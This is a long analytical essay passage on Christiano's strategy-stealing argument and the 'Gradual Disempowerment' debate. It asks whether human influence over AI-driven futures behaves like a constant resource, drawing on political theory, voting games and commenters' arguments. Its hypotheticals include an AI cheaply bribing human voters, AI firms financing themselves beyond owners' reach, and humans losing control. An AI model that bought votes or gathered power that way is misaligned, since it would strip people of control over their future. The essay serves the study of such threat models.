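Peter Morriss, a political philosopher, made a related objection in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). He used the term "vehicle fallacy" for the mistake of equating power with the things that produce it. The idea of a vehicle comes from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, so alcohol is the vehicle of that power, but the alcohol and the power are different things. In the same way, an army is a vehicle of its commander's power. The army's size is good evidence of what the commander can do, but it is not conclusive.

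Keith Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replied that there is no fallacy if one measures resources relative to other people's. The power of money depends on how much everyone else has. A bidder with $1 million gets the painting if the richest rival has $900,000, but not if that rival has $1.1 million. This helps Christiano a little, because he counts shares, which are already relative. But Dowding concludes that strategic considerations are part of the concept of power, so one would also have to know what the other bidders want and whether they might pool their money.

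In a footnote he mentions studies of US state supreme courts, where every judge has one vote. On courts where the judges vote in order of seniority, decisions go with the first voters more often than on courts that use reverse or random order. Voting first appears to give senior judges influence that a count of votes would not show.

### Whether power can be exchanged like money

Strong countries often fail to get their way against weak ones, as the United States did in Vietnam. David Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, considered two explanations. The strong country may have used its resources badly, or its resources may not have suited the conflict, like an excellent bridge hand in a poker game. Baldwin thought that analysts relied too much on the first explanation because they assumed that resources useful in one situation would be useful in the next.

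Baldwin held that no political resource is nearly as exchangeable as money is in an economy, where prices let people compare unlike things. An oil company can easily turn an oil field into a factory by selling one and buying the other, but a country that can deter a nuclear attack has no comparable way to turn this ability into leadership of the developing world. Baldwin accepted that some political resources are more widely useful than others. He would have ranked hula hoops near the bottom, and money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats near the top.

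Some assets hurt whoever uses them in the wrong setting. Baldwin wrote that threatening the voters of New Haven with a nuclear attack would be a sure way to lose a mayoral election there.

He advised specifying who is trying to get whom to do what before judging how powerful anyone is. He compared this to asking an architect whether he plans a birdhouse or a cathedral before deciding if he has enough materials. The advice is good, but it raises a problem for Christiano's argument, in which humans are waiting to find out what they want. They could at best prepare for a range of goals, and their share of influence would depend on which goals were included.

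Robert Art, another scholar of international relations, replied in *American Foreign Policy and the Fungibility of Force* (1996) that military power is more exchangeable than Baldwin allowed. He described two ways it works outside war. In spillover, an army that keeps a region safe also affects trade and investment there, even if nobody mentions the army in trade talks. In linkage, a government trades protection for a concession on something else. In 1967, for instance, West Germany wanted American troops to stay and the United States wanted help paying for them, so the head of West Germany's central bank promised in writing not to exchange the bank's dollars for American gold.

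Art did not claim that force is as exchangeable as money, so he and Baldwin disagreed about how exchangeable it is. The German example supports Art because soldiers did bring a financial benefit. It also supports Baldwin because the trade depended on Germany's need for protection. The United States could not have got the same promise from Switzerland by offering to station troops there.

### Testing for a constant total

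Taylor's theorem in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* requires shares that add up to one whatever the players do. A committee of three voters shows how badly influence fits this requirement. Count one unit of influence for each pivotal voter:

| Votes cast | Total under majority rule | Total if all three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 0 | 3 |
| Two yes, one no | 2 | 1 |
| One yes, two no | 2 | 0 |
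| Three no | 0 | 0 |

Suppose three people all vote yes on a proposal. Under majority rule, any one of them could switch without stopping it, so nobody is pivotal. If the proposal needs all three votes, each of them could stop it, so all three are pivotal. Their total influence is 0 in the first case and 3 in the second, even though the votes and the result are the same.

The difference remains after averaging over all possible votes. If every voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, the average total is 1.5 under majority rule and 0.75 under the unanimity rule. The average total also depends on the size of the committee, and is about 8 with 99 voters and majority rule. A change of rules or membership can therefore create or destroy influence without transferring it between people.

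The three voters who all said yes got what they wanted, although none of them had any influence by this count. The political philosopher Brian Barry called such people lucky rather than powerful, and Dowding attributes such luck to how far people's preferences happen to agree. A human majority that broadly agreed about the future could be in the same position. It would be safe as long as the agreement lasted, but an individual member might have no influence to save in case she changed her mind.

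The Banzhaf index adds up to one only because its formula divides each member's score by the total. That is a reasonable way to compare the members of one committee, but it is not evidence that the total amount of influence is constant.

Alex Turner met the same problem when he and Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER, his measure of how well an agent can do across many goals, to games with several players. They measured each player's power by how well she could do by changing her own strategy while everyone else's stayed fixed. For example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a prize of 1 if the coins match, and the second wins it if they don't. If both always show heads, the first already wins 1, and the second could win 1 by switching to tails, so their power adds up to 2 even though there is only one prize. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than a half whatever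 she does, and the total is 1.

In general, the players' total power equals the prize only when no player could gain by changing her strategy alone, and otherwise it is larger. A reader found it odd that players have more total power when they play badly, and suggested using each player's share of the total instead. The reply was that this would be misleading because it makes a varying quantity look constant.

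The example is encouraging for Christiano in one respect, but only if the prize is fixed. In such a game, very capable players would have little left to gain from each other's mistakes, so their power would add up to the prize.

### The button game

Wei Dai designed a small game to show what can happen when it isn't. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. A would rather win but is fairly content if B does. B cares only about winning:

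| Result | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and has a button. If she presses it, there is a 60% chance that she wins and a 40% chance that both players lose. She can also surrender, which gives B the win, or pass the button to B. B then has the same three choices, and pressing the button gives him the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning and they cannot both lose.

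If A passes, B will press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to him and passing is worth 1.5. A can foresee this, so she expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing. She expects 1.8 from pressing and gets 2 for certain by surrendering. She therefore surrenders at once, and B wins without pressing the button.

A had the same button as B, with the same odds, had it first, and planned no worse than he did. If she had placed no value on B's victory, she would have pressed the button and had a 60% chance of winning. She surrenders as long as B's victory is worth more than 1.8 to her, which is 60% of the value of her own. She could copy B's strategy, but that would leave her worse off by her own standards, because it carries a serious risk of an outcome she wants to avoid more than he does.

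Changing the order doesn't solve A's problem. If B goes first, he knows A would pass the button back, since an even chance of either player winning is worth 2.5 to her. That even chance is worth only 1.5 to him, so he presses the button, and A's expected payoff is 1.2.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that the real contest would be close to unit-sum if people had almost completely solved alignment. Like Christiano, he thinks the total is mostly fixed for people who care mainly about the very long run, with a few exceptions such as a physical catastrophe that destroys space itself. He agreed that strategy-stealing can fail in other ways, such as by requiring unpleasant measures, which might include living in a bunker protected from engineered diseases and dangerous ideas.

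Wei Dai was not convinced that the total is fixed even in space, because wars could destroy part of it, so threats of the kind Christiano described would work there too. He also pointed to the economist Robin Hanson's argument that colonists might burn up much of what they find in a race to get further. Greenblatt thought that a tiny fraction of available resources could launch a huge number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more would gain little. Another commenter agreed that a little extra speed makes hardly any difference that close to the speed of light. Wei Dai replied that a colonist could spend the energy on more ships instead.

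He illustrated the worry with two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns an amount $c$ of what it owns, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to the amounts burned. Player A ends up with:

$$U_A=(0.5-c_A)+\frac{c_A}{c_A+c_B}$$

Each does best by burning 0.25 if the other does too. They then split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without a race, they would have had 1 each, so the race wastes a quarter of the two galaxies without changing their shares.

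In the model, the 99 human groups among Christiano's hundred end up with more if they act together against the AI. If each of the hundred groups starts with 1% of the first galaxy and they all compete separately for the second, each burns 99% of what it owns. The human groups keep 99% of what is left, as the strategy-stealing argument implies, but only about one galaxy out of two is left. If the human groups act as one player, they need to burn only 0.09 of a galaxy. The AI burns all its 0.01 and gets a tenth of the second galaxy. The humans' share falls to about 95%, but they finish with 1.8 galaxies instead of 1.

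Nobody knows whether the race would look like this. The formula assumes that extra effort always brings a larger share, which Greenblatt doubts. The players might also negotiate, which he thinks would be fairly easy. Wei Dai answered that A and B also reach an efficient result in the button game, since neither takes the risk, but the more cautious player still does badly.

One commenter defended the usual practice of starting with strategy-stealing and looking for reasons it fails in a given case, and counted only two of Christiano's eleven failures as coming from a total that varies. This is a fair defence of the argument as a checklist, but it offers little reassurance to someone who wants to rely on the 99%, because a single failure of this kind could decide the outcome.

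### Political currencies

The case for treating influence as a resource is older than the strategy-stealing argument. In 1927 the political scientist George Catlin wrote that economics could not have become a science without money, and that politics needed a unit of its own. In the 1960s the sociologist Talcott Parsons thought he had found one. He described power as a "generalized symbolic medium which circulates much like money" (quoted in Baldwin, 1971, *Money and Power*). He treated influence, in the sense of persuasion, as another such medium.

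Karl Deutsch, who worked on the idea with Parsons, explained what political money might do. In the simplest case, households barter with a ruler, giving support in return for particular decisions, as when a farmer backs the government because it will build a bridge. In a more developed system, people give the government their general loyalty, and it takes general responsibility. The farmer then supports it even in a year when it builds nothing near him, much as a shopkeeper accepts banknotes without knowing what she will spend them on.

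This describes something real well, but it doesn't establish the constant total that Christiano needs. Parsons denied that the total amount of power is constant, and he compared governments to banks. If someone deposits $100 and the bank lends $90 of it, the depositor still has $100 and the borrower has $90 to spend. Similarly, a trusted government can take on more commitments than it could enforce if everybody resisted at once. Total power grows as trust grows, and it can collapse as suddenly as a bank does when all its customers want their money on the same day.

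Baldwin objected instead that money should be compared with the base of power, and purchasing power with power itself. Robinson Crusoe could have had a chest full of coins, but he had no purchasing power until somebody else arrived on the island. An American quarter has purchasing power in Chicago but none in a French vending machine. Baldwin thought Parsons had conflated money with purchasing power, and so had not yet found anything that does for politics what money does for trade. He noted that the sociologist James Coleman had at first made much the same complaint about Parsons's use of "influence", then dropped it without saying why.

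Coleman later built a model that makes the resource picture precise, most fully in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). Actors control events and trade that control. An event is valuable if powerful actors care about it, and an actor is powerful if it controls valuable events. These definitions depend on each other, and together they produce equations with one solution.

Suppose an upper town controls a dam and a lower town controls the only road. The upper town puts a quarter of its interest in the dam and three quarters in the road. The lower town cares equally about both. Let $r_1$ be the upper town's power and $r_2$ the lower town's. The upper town's power is the value of the dam, which is each town's interest in the dam multiplied by that town's power:

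$$r_1=0.25\,r_1+0.5\,r_2$$

So $0.75\,r_1=0.5\,r_2$. If the total is 1, the upper town has 0.4 and the lower town has 0.6. The upper town is weaker because it wants what the lower town has more strongly than the lower town wants what it has.

The towns then trade. The upper town spends 0.1 of its 0.4 on the dam, which costs 0.4, and so keeps 25% of the control over it. It spends the remaining 0.3 on the road, which costs 0.6, and gets 50% of the control over that. The lower town ends up with the other 75% of the control over the dam and the other 50% over the road.

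Here actors own, divide and exchange influence at a price. The total is 1 only because Coleman's method sets it to 1. A more serious problem for Christiano is that an actor's share depends on what other actors want. If the lower town's interests shifted to three quarters in the dam and a quarter in the road, each town would have a power of 0.5, although nothing had changed hands. If the lower town lost all interest in the dam, the upper town would have no power, even though it still owned the whole dam. People could be in the same position if they faced an AI that had no use for anything they controlled.

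Control over some events is also easier to divide than control over others. Towns can share a dam's water by the litre, but it is not obvious what it would mean for one town to have 75% of the control over whether to demolish the dam.

### Selling votes and saving them

Coleman's market assumes that a trade affects only the actors who make it. Votes violate this assumption because one person's vote helps decide what happens to everybody. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2007) how cheaply somebody could exploit this.

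In a hypothetical vote, 99 human groups are deciding on a law that would cost each of them $100. An AI that wants the law offers every group $1 for a yes vote, and promises to raise this to $101 if the group's vote decides the result. Each group is then $1 better off voting yes than no, whatever it expects the others to do, because the $101 more than covers its loss if its vote is decisive, and it gains the $1 if its vote makes no difference. So every group votes yes and the law passes by 99 to 0. Since no vote is decisive, the AI pays $99 in total for a law that costs the groups $9,900.

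A secret ballot would defeat the plan because the AI could not check how anyone had voted, and so would a binding agreement among the groups. But if votes were easy to sell, groups holding all the votes could lose control of the outcome for a hundredth of what it was worth to them. Most shareholders can sell their votes along with their shares, which is less dangerous because the buyer also bears part of any loss in the company's value.

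The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, a system that lets people save votes as they would money but not sell them. Each member of a committee has a stock of votes to spread over a series of decisions. Two members might disagree about two proposals, with the first valuing a win at 9 on one and 1 on the other, and the second valuing them the other way round. If each must cast one vote per proposal, both proposals tie, and breaking the ties by coin toss gives each member an expected value of 5. If each can instead cast both votes on the proposal she cares about more, both get 9.

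In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (2006), Casella, Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey tested the system in the laboratory. The participants did not find the best strategy, which is hard to calculate, but they cast more votes when they cared more, and that was enough to bring the group's total gains close to what the theory predicted. A later experiment by Casella, Palfrey and Raymond Riezman gave one side a permanent majority. The minority, which would have lost every ordinary vote, won some decisions, mostly when it cared a lot and the majority didn't.

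This comes surprisingly close to Christiano's picture. Suppose 99 human groups and an AI each have 100 votes to spend across a hundred decisions. If the human groups all vote the same way and each spend one vote per decision, the AI can spend all its votes on one decision and win it by 100 to 99. It then has 1% of the votes and wins 1% of the decisions.

But the AI chooses which decision it wins. If the decisions include ninety-nine road repairs and command of the army, it will choose the army. The humans could prevent this by planning together, since their 9,900 votes are enough to cast 101 on each of 98 decisions and leave the AI the two that matter least to them. The share of votes approximates the share of influence only if the decisions are about equally important and people respect the count. Votes saved over twenty years become worthless if someone then abolishes the committee.

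### Lotteries and pooled resources

In the simplest version of the lottery that Christiano suggested, each of the 99 groups puts in its 1% of the world's resources and one winner takes all 99%. Each group's expected share stays the same, since it has a 1 in 99 chance of getting 99 times as much. The winner can then plan as a single actor. The AI doesn't take part in the lottery, so it can't win the humans' share.

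The lottery would still be terrible for many groups. People who mainly want to live safely in their own valley might be nearly satisfied with 1% of the resources, but the lottery would give them about a 99% chance of ending up with nothing. Groups with very large ambitions might not mind the risk. Christiano's other suggestion, voting on the use of pooled resources, would suit the cautious groups better. For example, all the groups might agree to let the lottery's winner decide what to build and let the losers forbid weapons by majority vote. The losers would then depend on the veto still working when the winner controlled nearly everything.

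A lottery can also make voters' power add up, which the three-person committee could not do. Suppose that each of the three voters writes yes or no on a ballot and the chair draws one ballot at random to decide. A voter who changes her vote from no to yes raises the chance of a yes by exactly one third, whatever the other two have written. On Dahl's measure each voter has a power of $\frac{1}{3}$, and the total is always 1 without dividing by anything. With a hundred voters, each would have a power of one hundredth, and the power of any group would be the sum of its members' shares.

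So an institution can make influence over a collective outcome add up the way a resource does. The drawback, as with drawing lots for the chair, is that the AI might decide the whole question. Chance matters less if the voters draw a new ballot for each of many questions, because an AI with one ballot in a hundred will win close to 1% of them. A single irreversible decision has no later draws to balance the result.

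Akhil Amar, an American law professor, proposed in 1984 to elect legislators by drawing one ballot at random in each district. A party with 40% support in each of 435 districts would win 174 seats on average, and between 154 and 194 about 95% of the time, so its share of seats would be close to its share of voters. But if the legislators then passed laws by simple majority, a united opposition could still defeat the party on every bill. Making the party's influence over laws proportional to its support would require a lottery for bills as well.

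### Where the resource picture holds

Treating influence as a resource can work well in the right conditions, such as those in New Zealand's fisheries. A company with 10% of the quota for a species may catch 10% of the annual commercial total. It can sell the quota, lease it out or keep it for decades, and one tonne of a given species is much like another. The owners want fish to sell and don't much care who catches the rest. Under these conditions, it makes sense to talk about shares of a constant total.

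Influence over collective outcomes is roughly like a flexible resource when an institution divides it into many decisions of similar weight, lets people save or trade their claims without harming others, and can make the strongest members honour the result. Storable votes and repeated lotteries meet some of these conditions. The parties must also want much the same thing from the total, and it must be impossible for any of them to profit by threatening to destroy it.

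Treating influence as a resource works poorly for a winner-take-all vote between fixed blocs, and even less well for a choice that people make only once. If a government must decide whether to hand its army over to an AI system, a group can't win 1% of the decision and save it for later. The comparison also fails if one side doesn't need the other's cooperation. For example, a town that needs its neighbor's cooperation on a dam can do without it once the town stops caring about the dam.

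Even in the fisheries, owning quota gives no right to decide the total catch. The minister sets the total for each species, usually after much lobbying and scientific advice. A minister who owns no quota can halve that total, and a company with 10% of the quota will still have 10% of the smaller catch.

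## Whether owning the resources is enough to keep control

After *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025, researchers argued in online comments about whether people who still own nearly everything, and whose AI systems are loyal to them, could lose control anyway. A share of fishing quota raises the same problem on a much smaller scale, since it is worth having only while somebody keeps the fish from running out. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the owners could lose control because aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, while its critics thought that it very nearly would be.

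The two sides often meant different things by "keeping control". In a town on a lake, ten people might own all the boats and a thousand others none. If each owner has an AI captain that does exactly what she wants, some humans clearly still have power, but most people in the town have very little. And if every owner tells her captain to catch as much as possible before the others do, the lake may be empty in five years, which none of the ten wanted. So some humans can keep control while most do not, and those who keep it may still be unable to steer what happens to everyone.

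### The argument from self-interest

Ryan Greenblatt made the best-developed case against the paper. He was sceptical of its scenario if people can align an AI system with a single person at little extra cost. Humans own the capital, he argued, and can use some of it to get AI representatives, which would be cheap and good enough to look after each owner's interests in detail. Something like the strategy-stealing assumption could then hold, and owners who save their capital rather than spend it could expect to end up with the share they began with.

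This argument doesn't need owners to cooperate. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their own power, so before they change an organisation they can ask an AI adviser where the change would lead. If the answer is that they would end up powerless, they'll choose something else. Greenblatt thought it would be a strange mistake for the people who run a company to hand it to an AI that served the company's mission statement instead of them. If a few organisations went wrong, the rest of the world could take them to court.

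He expected some losses, but thought most would happen only once. States might gain power over citizens, for example, or groups might compete by paying larger bribes. Both change which humans hold power without taking it away from humans. He guessed that even a reckless industrial boom that boiled the oceans would bring industrial growth forward by much less than a year, so people could forbid it or protect themselves without giving up much.

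Greenblatt was also happy for AI systems to make the decisions. He cared about who ultimately gets to spend the profits and who determines what the world's compute is used for in the long run. On this view, an owner who lets an AI run her company has lost nothing important if she still receives the profits and the AI would stop when she told it to.

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion under three conditions: AI systems don't tell serious lies or tamper with measurements, societies don't give AI systems strong property rights before being confident of the systems' values, and no war breaks out that could destroy humanity. He pointed out that shareholders rarely understand what their companies are doing today, yet companies mostly serve them well enough that people are glad to buy shares. He expected that if AI ran the companies, shareholders would get most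 of the earnings and could spend them on whatever they valued, such as art or filling the world with happy lizards.

Roger asked for a simple story, plausible at each step, that ends with AI systems settling the stars for purposes no human endorses while the remaining humans starve. He wanted to know how the shareholders lost their purchasing power, and why no politician won an election by complaining that people were starving while the government built gold statues to AI gods.

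One of the paper's authors replied that AI systems could gain power in practice without gaining legal rights, because competition would reward owners for letting them make more decisions. An executive who noticed her company doing harm to stay competitive could close a department, but this wouldn't stop her competitors. Another commenter added that an AI could work through a human who lent it a bank account. These replies explain how owners might become inattentive, but not who would cut off their dividends. Roger still thought the story had gaps, and he was probably right about the version in which every human loses.

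*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also finds the paper's economic argument unconvincing as stated, though it accepts that humans will no longer earn wages. It gives more weight to a version in which AI systems are partly misaligned but do not seek power, which it calls perhaps plausible. That version is outside the scope of the strategy-stealing argument, which assumes that alignment has worked.

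### Who steers an institution

Jan Kulveit, one of the paper's lead authors, thought Greenblatt overestimated how much control people have even now. A chief executive or a prime minister has personal aims, but spends much of her time doing what the company or the state needs to survive and grow. Kulveit described the relationship as mutually beneficial, since the leader gets status and money in return. She may sincerely believe she is choosing freely.

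If this is right, it matters a great deal whom AI systems are loyal to. Kulveit pointed out that organisations, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI. A system loyal to a ministry would help the ministry, which may care less about citizens than it appears to, since until now it has needed them to run it. He imagined asking a wise and honest AI whether humanity was losing control. The AI might politely answer that the government needed massive reform, but that the AI was not allowed to help destabilise it and could offer some mental health advice instead.

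Paul Christiano has been more optimistic about people's ability to overrule institutions. In *What failure looks like* (2019) he argued that humans can steer the world for now by thinking and talking about the future they want, even as institutions drift towards whatever is easy to measure, such as profit or reported crime. He feared that the balance between the two would change as machine learning got better at pursuing measurable goals, but the AI systems in that essay were not properly aligned with anyone. In a later exchange he suggested that if companies' AI managers were truly loyal to human shareholders, they would notice that events were going badly for humans and coordinate to prevent it.

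The evidence seems mixed. Shareholders sometimes replace a chief executive, and governments close agencies. But OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman and still had to take him back, because they depended on staff who might leave. Loyal AI staff would have made the directors more powerful, which supports Greenblatt. But this would be true only if the AI took orders from the directors and not from Altman, which supports Kulveit's concern about whom the systems serve.

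Kulveit said that no current AI system is aligned to an individual user in the required sense, and that nobody seriously aims at it. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposed a law that would help by requiring AI developers to give other companies deep access to their models, so that those companies could compete to adapt the models to different users' interests. Developers would not have to publish the models for anyone to download. A trade union could then hire a provider it trusted instead of relying on the developer's idea of what a union wants. Kulveit agreed that personal representatives would help but did not think they would solve the problem.

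The British monarchy shows how far formal control can outlast real control. The king still appoints the prime minister and must approve every law, but no monarch has refused to approve one since 1708. A commenter who discussed this example with the paper's defenders thought kings gave up power peacefully because Parliament had already beheaded one king and the French had beheaded another. The equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force, after which others surrendered without a fight. This is a good reason not to treat the monarchy as proof that rulers lose power through gradual drift alone, but the example still shows that an owner can keep property and a title after losing control over decisions.

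### What it costs to keep people in charge

David Krueger, another co-author of the paper, thought that anyone who insisted on staying in control would be at a competitive disadvantage. He imagined two teams of humans and AI systems. The humans in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in team B ask for the same thing, but also tell their AI to make sure they remain in charge. The more powerful team at the end of the week survives. Krueger expected team A to survive, with its humans no longer in power.

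Speed is part of the reason. If an AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for a real one will lose to one that doesn't wait. Krueger also expected people to take risks with systems that merely seemed aligned, because checking would be slow and expensive. Someone might accept a successor system with only a 90% chance of being aligned if it was more likely to win.

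Greenblatt questioned why only one team could survive. He then proposed a version with two AI companies, A and B, in which B is randomly placed anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does and let its owners decide how to spend what it gains in the end. It needs to set aside only a little to keep them alive. B therefore has almost a 50% chance of winning, even if the winner takes everything.

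If alignment isn't solved, B has to stop and work on it. Greenblatt supposed that a month's delay would give B an even chance of success. B then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which is true for two of the six months in the range. Its chance of ending up in first place with a loyal AI is:

$$\frac{2}{6}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{6}$$

This is a third of what B had before, so a single month of caution greatly hurts B in a race with one winner. Greenblatt argued that B takes this loss only once. He thought he and Krueger disagreed mainly about whether safety would remain a disadvantage forever.

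Suppose teams A and B can both survive, start at the same size, and would normally double in size every year. If B stops for a month and then grows as fast as A, it keeps about 48.6% of the total from then on. If B always grows 5% more slowly because people keep checking the AI's work, its share falls with every doubling.

But growth has physical limits. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much, so a team could double its energy use about 44 times before using all the sun's output. With a permanent 5% handicap, B would complete 2.2 fewer doublings and end up with about 18% of the total. That is a heavy loss, though much smaller than that of Krueger's team B. B would lose more if expansion continued to other stars or if A used its lead to attack.

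Another commenter illustrated the same point about competition with an example of two firms that each spend $10,000 a month. The first spends $5,000 on one human and $5,000 on five AI workers, while the second employs ten AI workers. The commenter argued that investors would prefer the second firm and the human would soon be out of a job. Greenblatt did not dispute this, but answered that feeding everyone costs around 1% of the world's present output and would cost a smaller fraction of a larger economy, so whoever owned the AI workers could keep everyone alive without falling far behind. The commenter objected that keeping everyone as comfortable as people are today would take closer to all of today's output.

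He then summarised Greenblatt's position as most humans losing control and some keeping it, and doubted that this was desirable. Greenblatt had already said that a typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring. He was denying the stronger claim that humans as a whole would end up with nothing, and his reasoning supports that denial fairly well. But it gives a person with no capital little reason to think she will be among those who keep control. People who own capital could afford to feed her, but nothing in the argument implies that they would.

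### When nearly everyone has to choose wisely

The strategy-stealing argument still holds if some owners act foolishly. If 1% of them ignore their AI advisers and waste everything, humanity loses about 1% of its share. One commenter applied Christiano's idea of a one-time loss to the case where people won't take advice, and concluded that if only 1% of humans listened, humanity would still keep a hundredth of its control over the future.

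Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered that some outcomes depend on nearly everyone. If half the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate an end to a dangerous race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues. He argued that Christiano's loyal managers would likewise have to overrule the shareholders to prevent a disaster, unless every shareholder put long-term interests ahead of short-term ones.

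Suppose a treaty works only if all of a hundred governments join, and each has an independent 99% chance of joining. The chance that all of them join is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The same 1% of foolishness that lost humanity 1% of its wealth now makes the treaty fail about 63% of the time. If the treaty needed only 95 members, it would almost certainly succeed, so its chance of success depends heavily on how many governments can refuse without the treaty failing.

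Byrnes also doubted that loyal AI would make people wiser. Venezuela's former president Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and they would have told him the controls would do harm, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. A religious community that hears of an AI talking people out of their faith will use a different AI. Someone who wants to believe something may watch two AI systems debate it and come away with better excuses for believing it. Byrnes suggested that American officials restricted testing early in the COVID-19 pandemic without ever asking whether testing should be illegal. Junior staff ask what the standard procedure is, and their superiors ask how to avoid embarrassment, so a loyal assistant might answer both questions well without changing what happens.

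Intent alignment is hard to define when people want incompatible things, such as a safe future and an undisturbed evening. Greenblatt and Christiano tend to assume that an AI that lets its user drift into disaster isn't doing what she wants. But Byrnes argued that an AI can respect a person's preferences as well as anyone could and still leave her unhappy or dead. Developers could build AI that pushes people towards their considered wishes, but the developers would then be deciding which wishes count.

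Duvenaud said that even perfectly loyal representatives might not solve collective problems in our favour, though he wasn't certain. He said this depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He gave the example of several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might agree to stop, or they might race to make threats or promises they can't take back, because whoever commits first can force the others to give way. A state with a less sophisticated diplomat might refuse even a fair treaty, fearing that it contained a trap its diplomat couldn't find.

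This is a good objection to an argument based on equal capability, because equally capable states could still be stuck in an arms race. Each state could use strategy-stealing to keep up with the others, which is how an arms race continues. The states might keep their original shares of military power while all becoming poorer and less safe. Wei Dai's button game raises a similar difficulty, since the more cautious player does badly despite being no less skilled.

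AI may also make agreements easier. A state might let an inspector's AI examine its weapons sites and report only whether the state had broken the treaty, which would protect its other secrets. Duvenaud thought that people might be fine if coordination is easy, but that they might knowingly walk into the trap if it is hard.

He applied the same doubt to a single country. In another example, a government starts using a slightly superhuman AI. Some people want its instructions to prioritize world peace, and others the nation's interests. The government settles on a muddled mixture, which rival factions then compete to edit. The AI never sorts out international cooperation and ends up serving the growth of one power structure, while everyone else permanently loses their influence. Each faction might have a loyal adviser throughout, but they would still be fighting over the institution's single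 set of instructions.

### Capital after people stop earning wages

Much of the later discussion concerns how long ownership would last if AI did nearly all the work. Rudolf Laine, who writes as L Rudolf L, argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that money will become better at getting things done after artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can replace human labour. A rich person today may struggle to turn money into results, because talented people are hard to recognise and often care about things other than pay. With AI, the same person could buy as many good AI workers as the budget allowed.

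This would help strategy-stealing in one way, by making capital easier to convert into achievements. But it would make it harder for people without capital to gain influence. Talent and hard work have let some poor people become rich or lead political movements, and Rudolf expected those routes to close. The influence people have through their work would pass to those who already owned a lot.

The economist Philip Trammell and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel took up the same question in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past. When a factory buys more machines, it also needs people to run them, so the growth of capital has tended to raise wages. If machines can run themselves, that effect disappears and Piketty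 becomes right. Trammell and Patel concluded that only heavy taxes on capital, in nearly every country, would then be likely to prevent extreme inequality. These taxes also depend on broad participation, because owners can move their capital to a country that stays out.

The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorer half of the world's adults owned about 2% of all wealth and the richest tenth about 76%. If AI ended wages tomorrow and influence were exactly proportional to wealth, humans could hold 99% of all influence while the poorer half of them held about 2%.

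In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), Beren Millidge doubted that even the owners of capital would keep their power. He compared them to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, who began with most of the wealth but failed to keep their share as new industries grew. Farmland made up more than half of Britain's wealth in 1700 but only a small part of it by 1914, so a family that kept all its land could still lose most of its relative position.

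Some aristocrats avoided this by investing in mines, railways or city property. An investor today can do so more easily by buying an index fund, which holds shares in hundreds or thousands of companies. But such a fund could lag, like the monkeys' funds in Duvenaud's forest, if the fastest growth happened in private companies or in firms that AI systems founded and financed among themselves. One reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* listed objections to the idea that everyone can simply own index funds, including the difficulty of indexing an economy during radical technological change.

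Greenblatt's representatives are an answer to this, since a loyal AI could find the new investments and buy them. That would work only if the owners were willing to sell, and a founder who already has all the money and compute she needs has no reason to sell shares to outsiders. The problem would be much smaller if new firms had to raise money from the humans who owned most of it. That seems likely at first, but less likely once AI firms can pay for their own expansion.

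Owners also depend on other people to respect their property. *Why do we need social singularity* argues that the expectation of transformative AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Workers who expected to lose their wages for good might demand a large tax on AI profits while strikes and votes still worked. Such a tax would shift wealth, and some control with it, from the owners to most other people.

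### Whether only matter and energy count in the end

Greenblatt's interest in what compute is doing in the long run points to a broader defence of the strategy-stealing argument, which is that offices, reputations and committee seats may convert badly into resources but matter only for a short time. Nearly all the matter and energy that anyone will ever use is still untouched. Whoever ends up with it can ignore what a parliament decided in 2040, so people should worry about their share of these resources rather than about who holds office.

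The defence is right about many things. Laws on spelling or planning permission probably won't affect who reaches other galaxies. Even a disastrous decade need not matter much if people recover with the same share of what remains.

However, people don't get matter and energy in proportion to a total that they already hold. Somebody first has to decide, or fail to decide, how unclaimed resources become property. Imagine a launch company that owns 60% of the world's rockets and 10% of its wealth. It has a thousand shareholders, out of 8 billion people. Its share of the new resources depends almost entirely on the rule:

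| How claims are settled | What the company and its owners get |
|---|---|
| Whoever arrives first keeps what they reach | About 60%, if rockets decide the race |
| Governments auction claims, and everyone bids the same part of their wealth | About 10% |
| Everyone alive gets an equal claim | About 0.00001% |

The company starts with the same rockets, money and owners in every row. Which row applies may depend on what a few governments do over a few years, and on who drafts the treaty. If the governments can't agree, the first row applies by default, so the company only needs to delay a vote until its ships have left.

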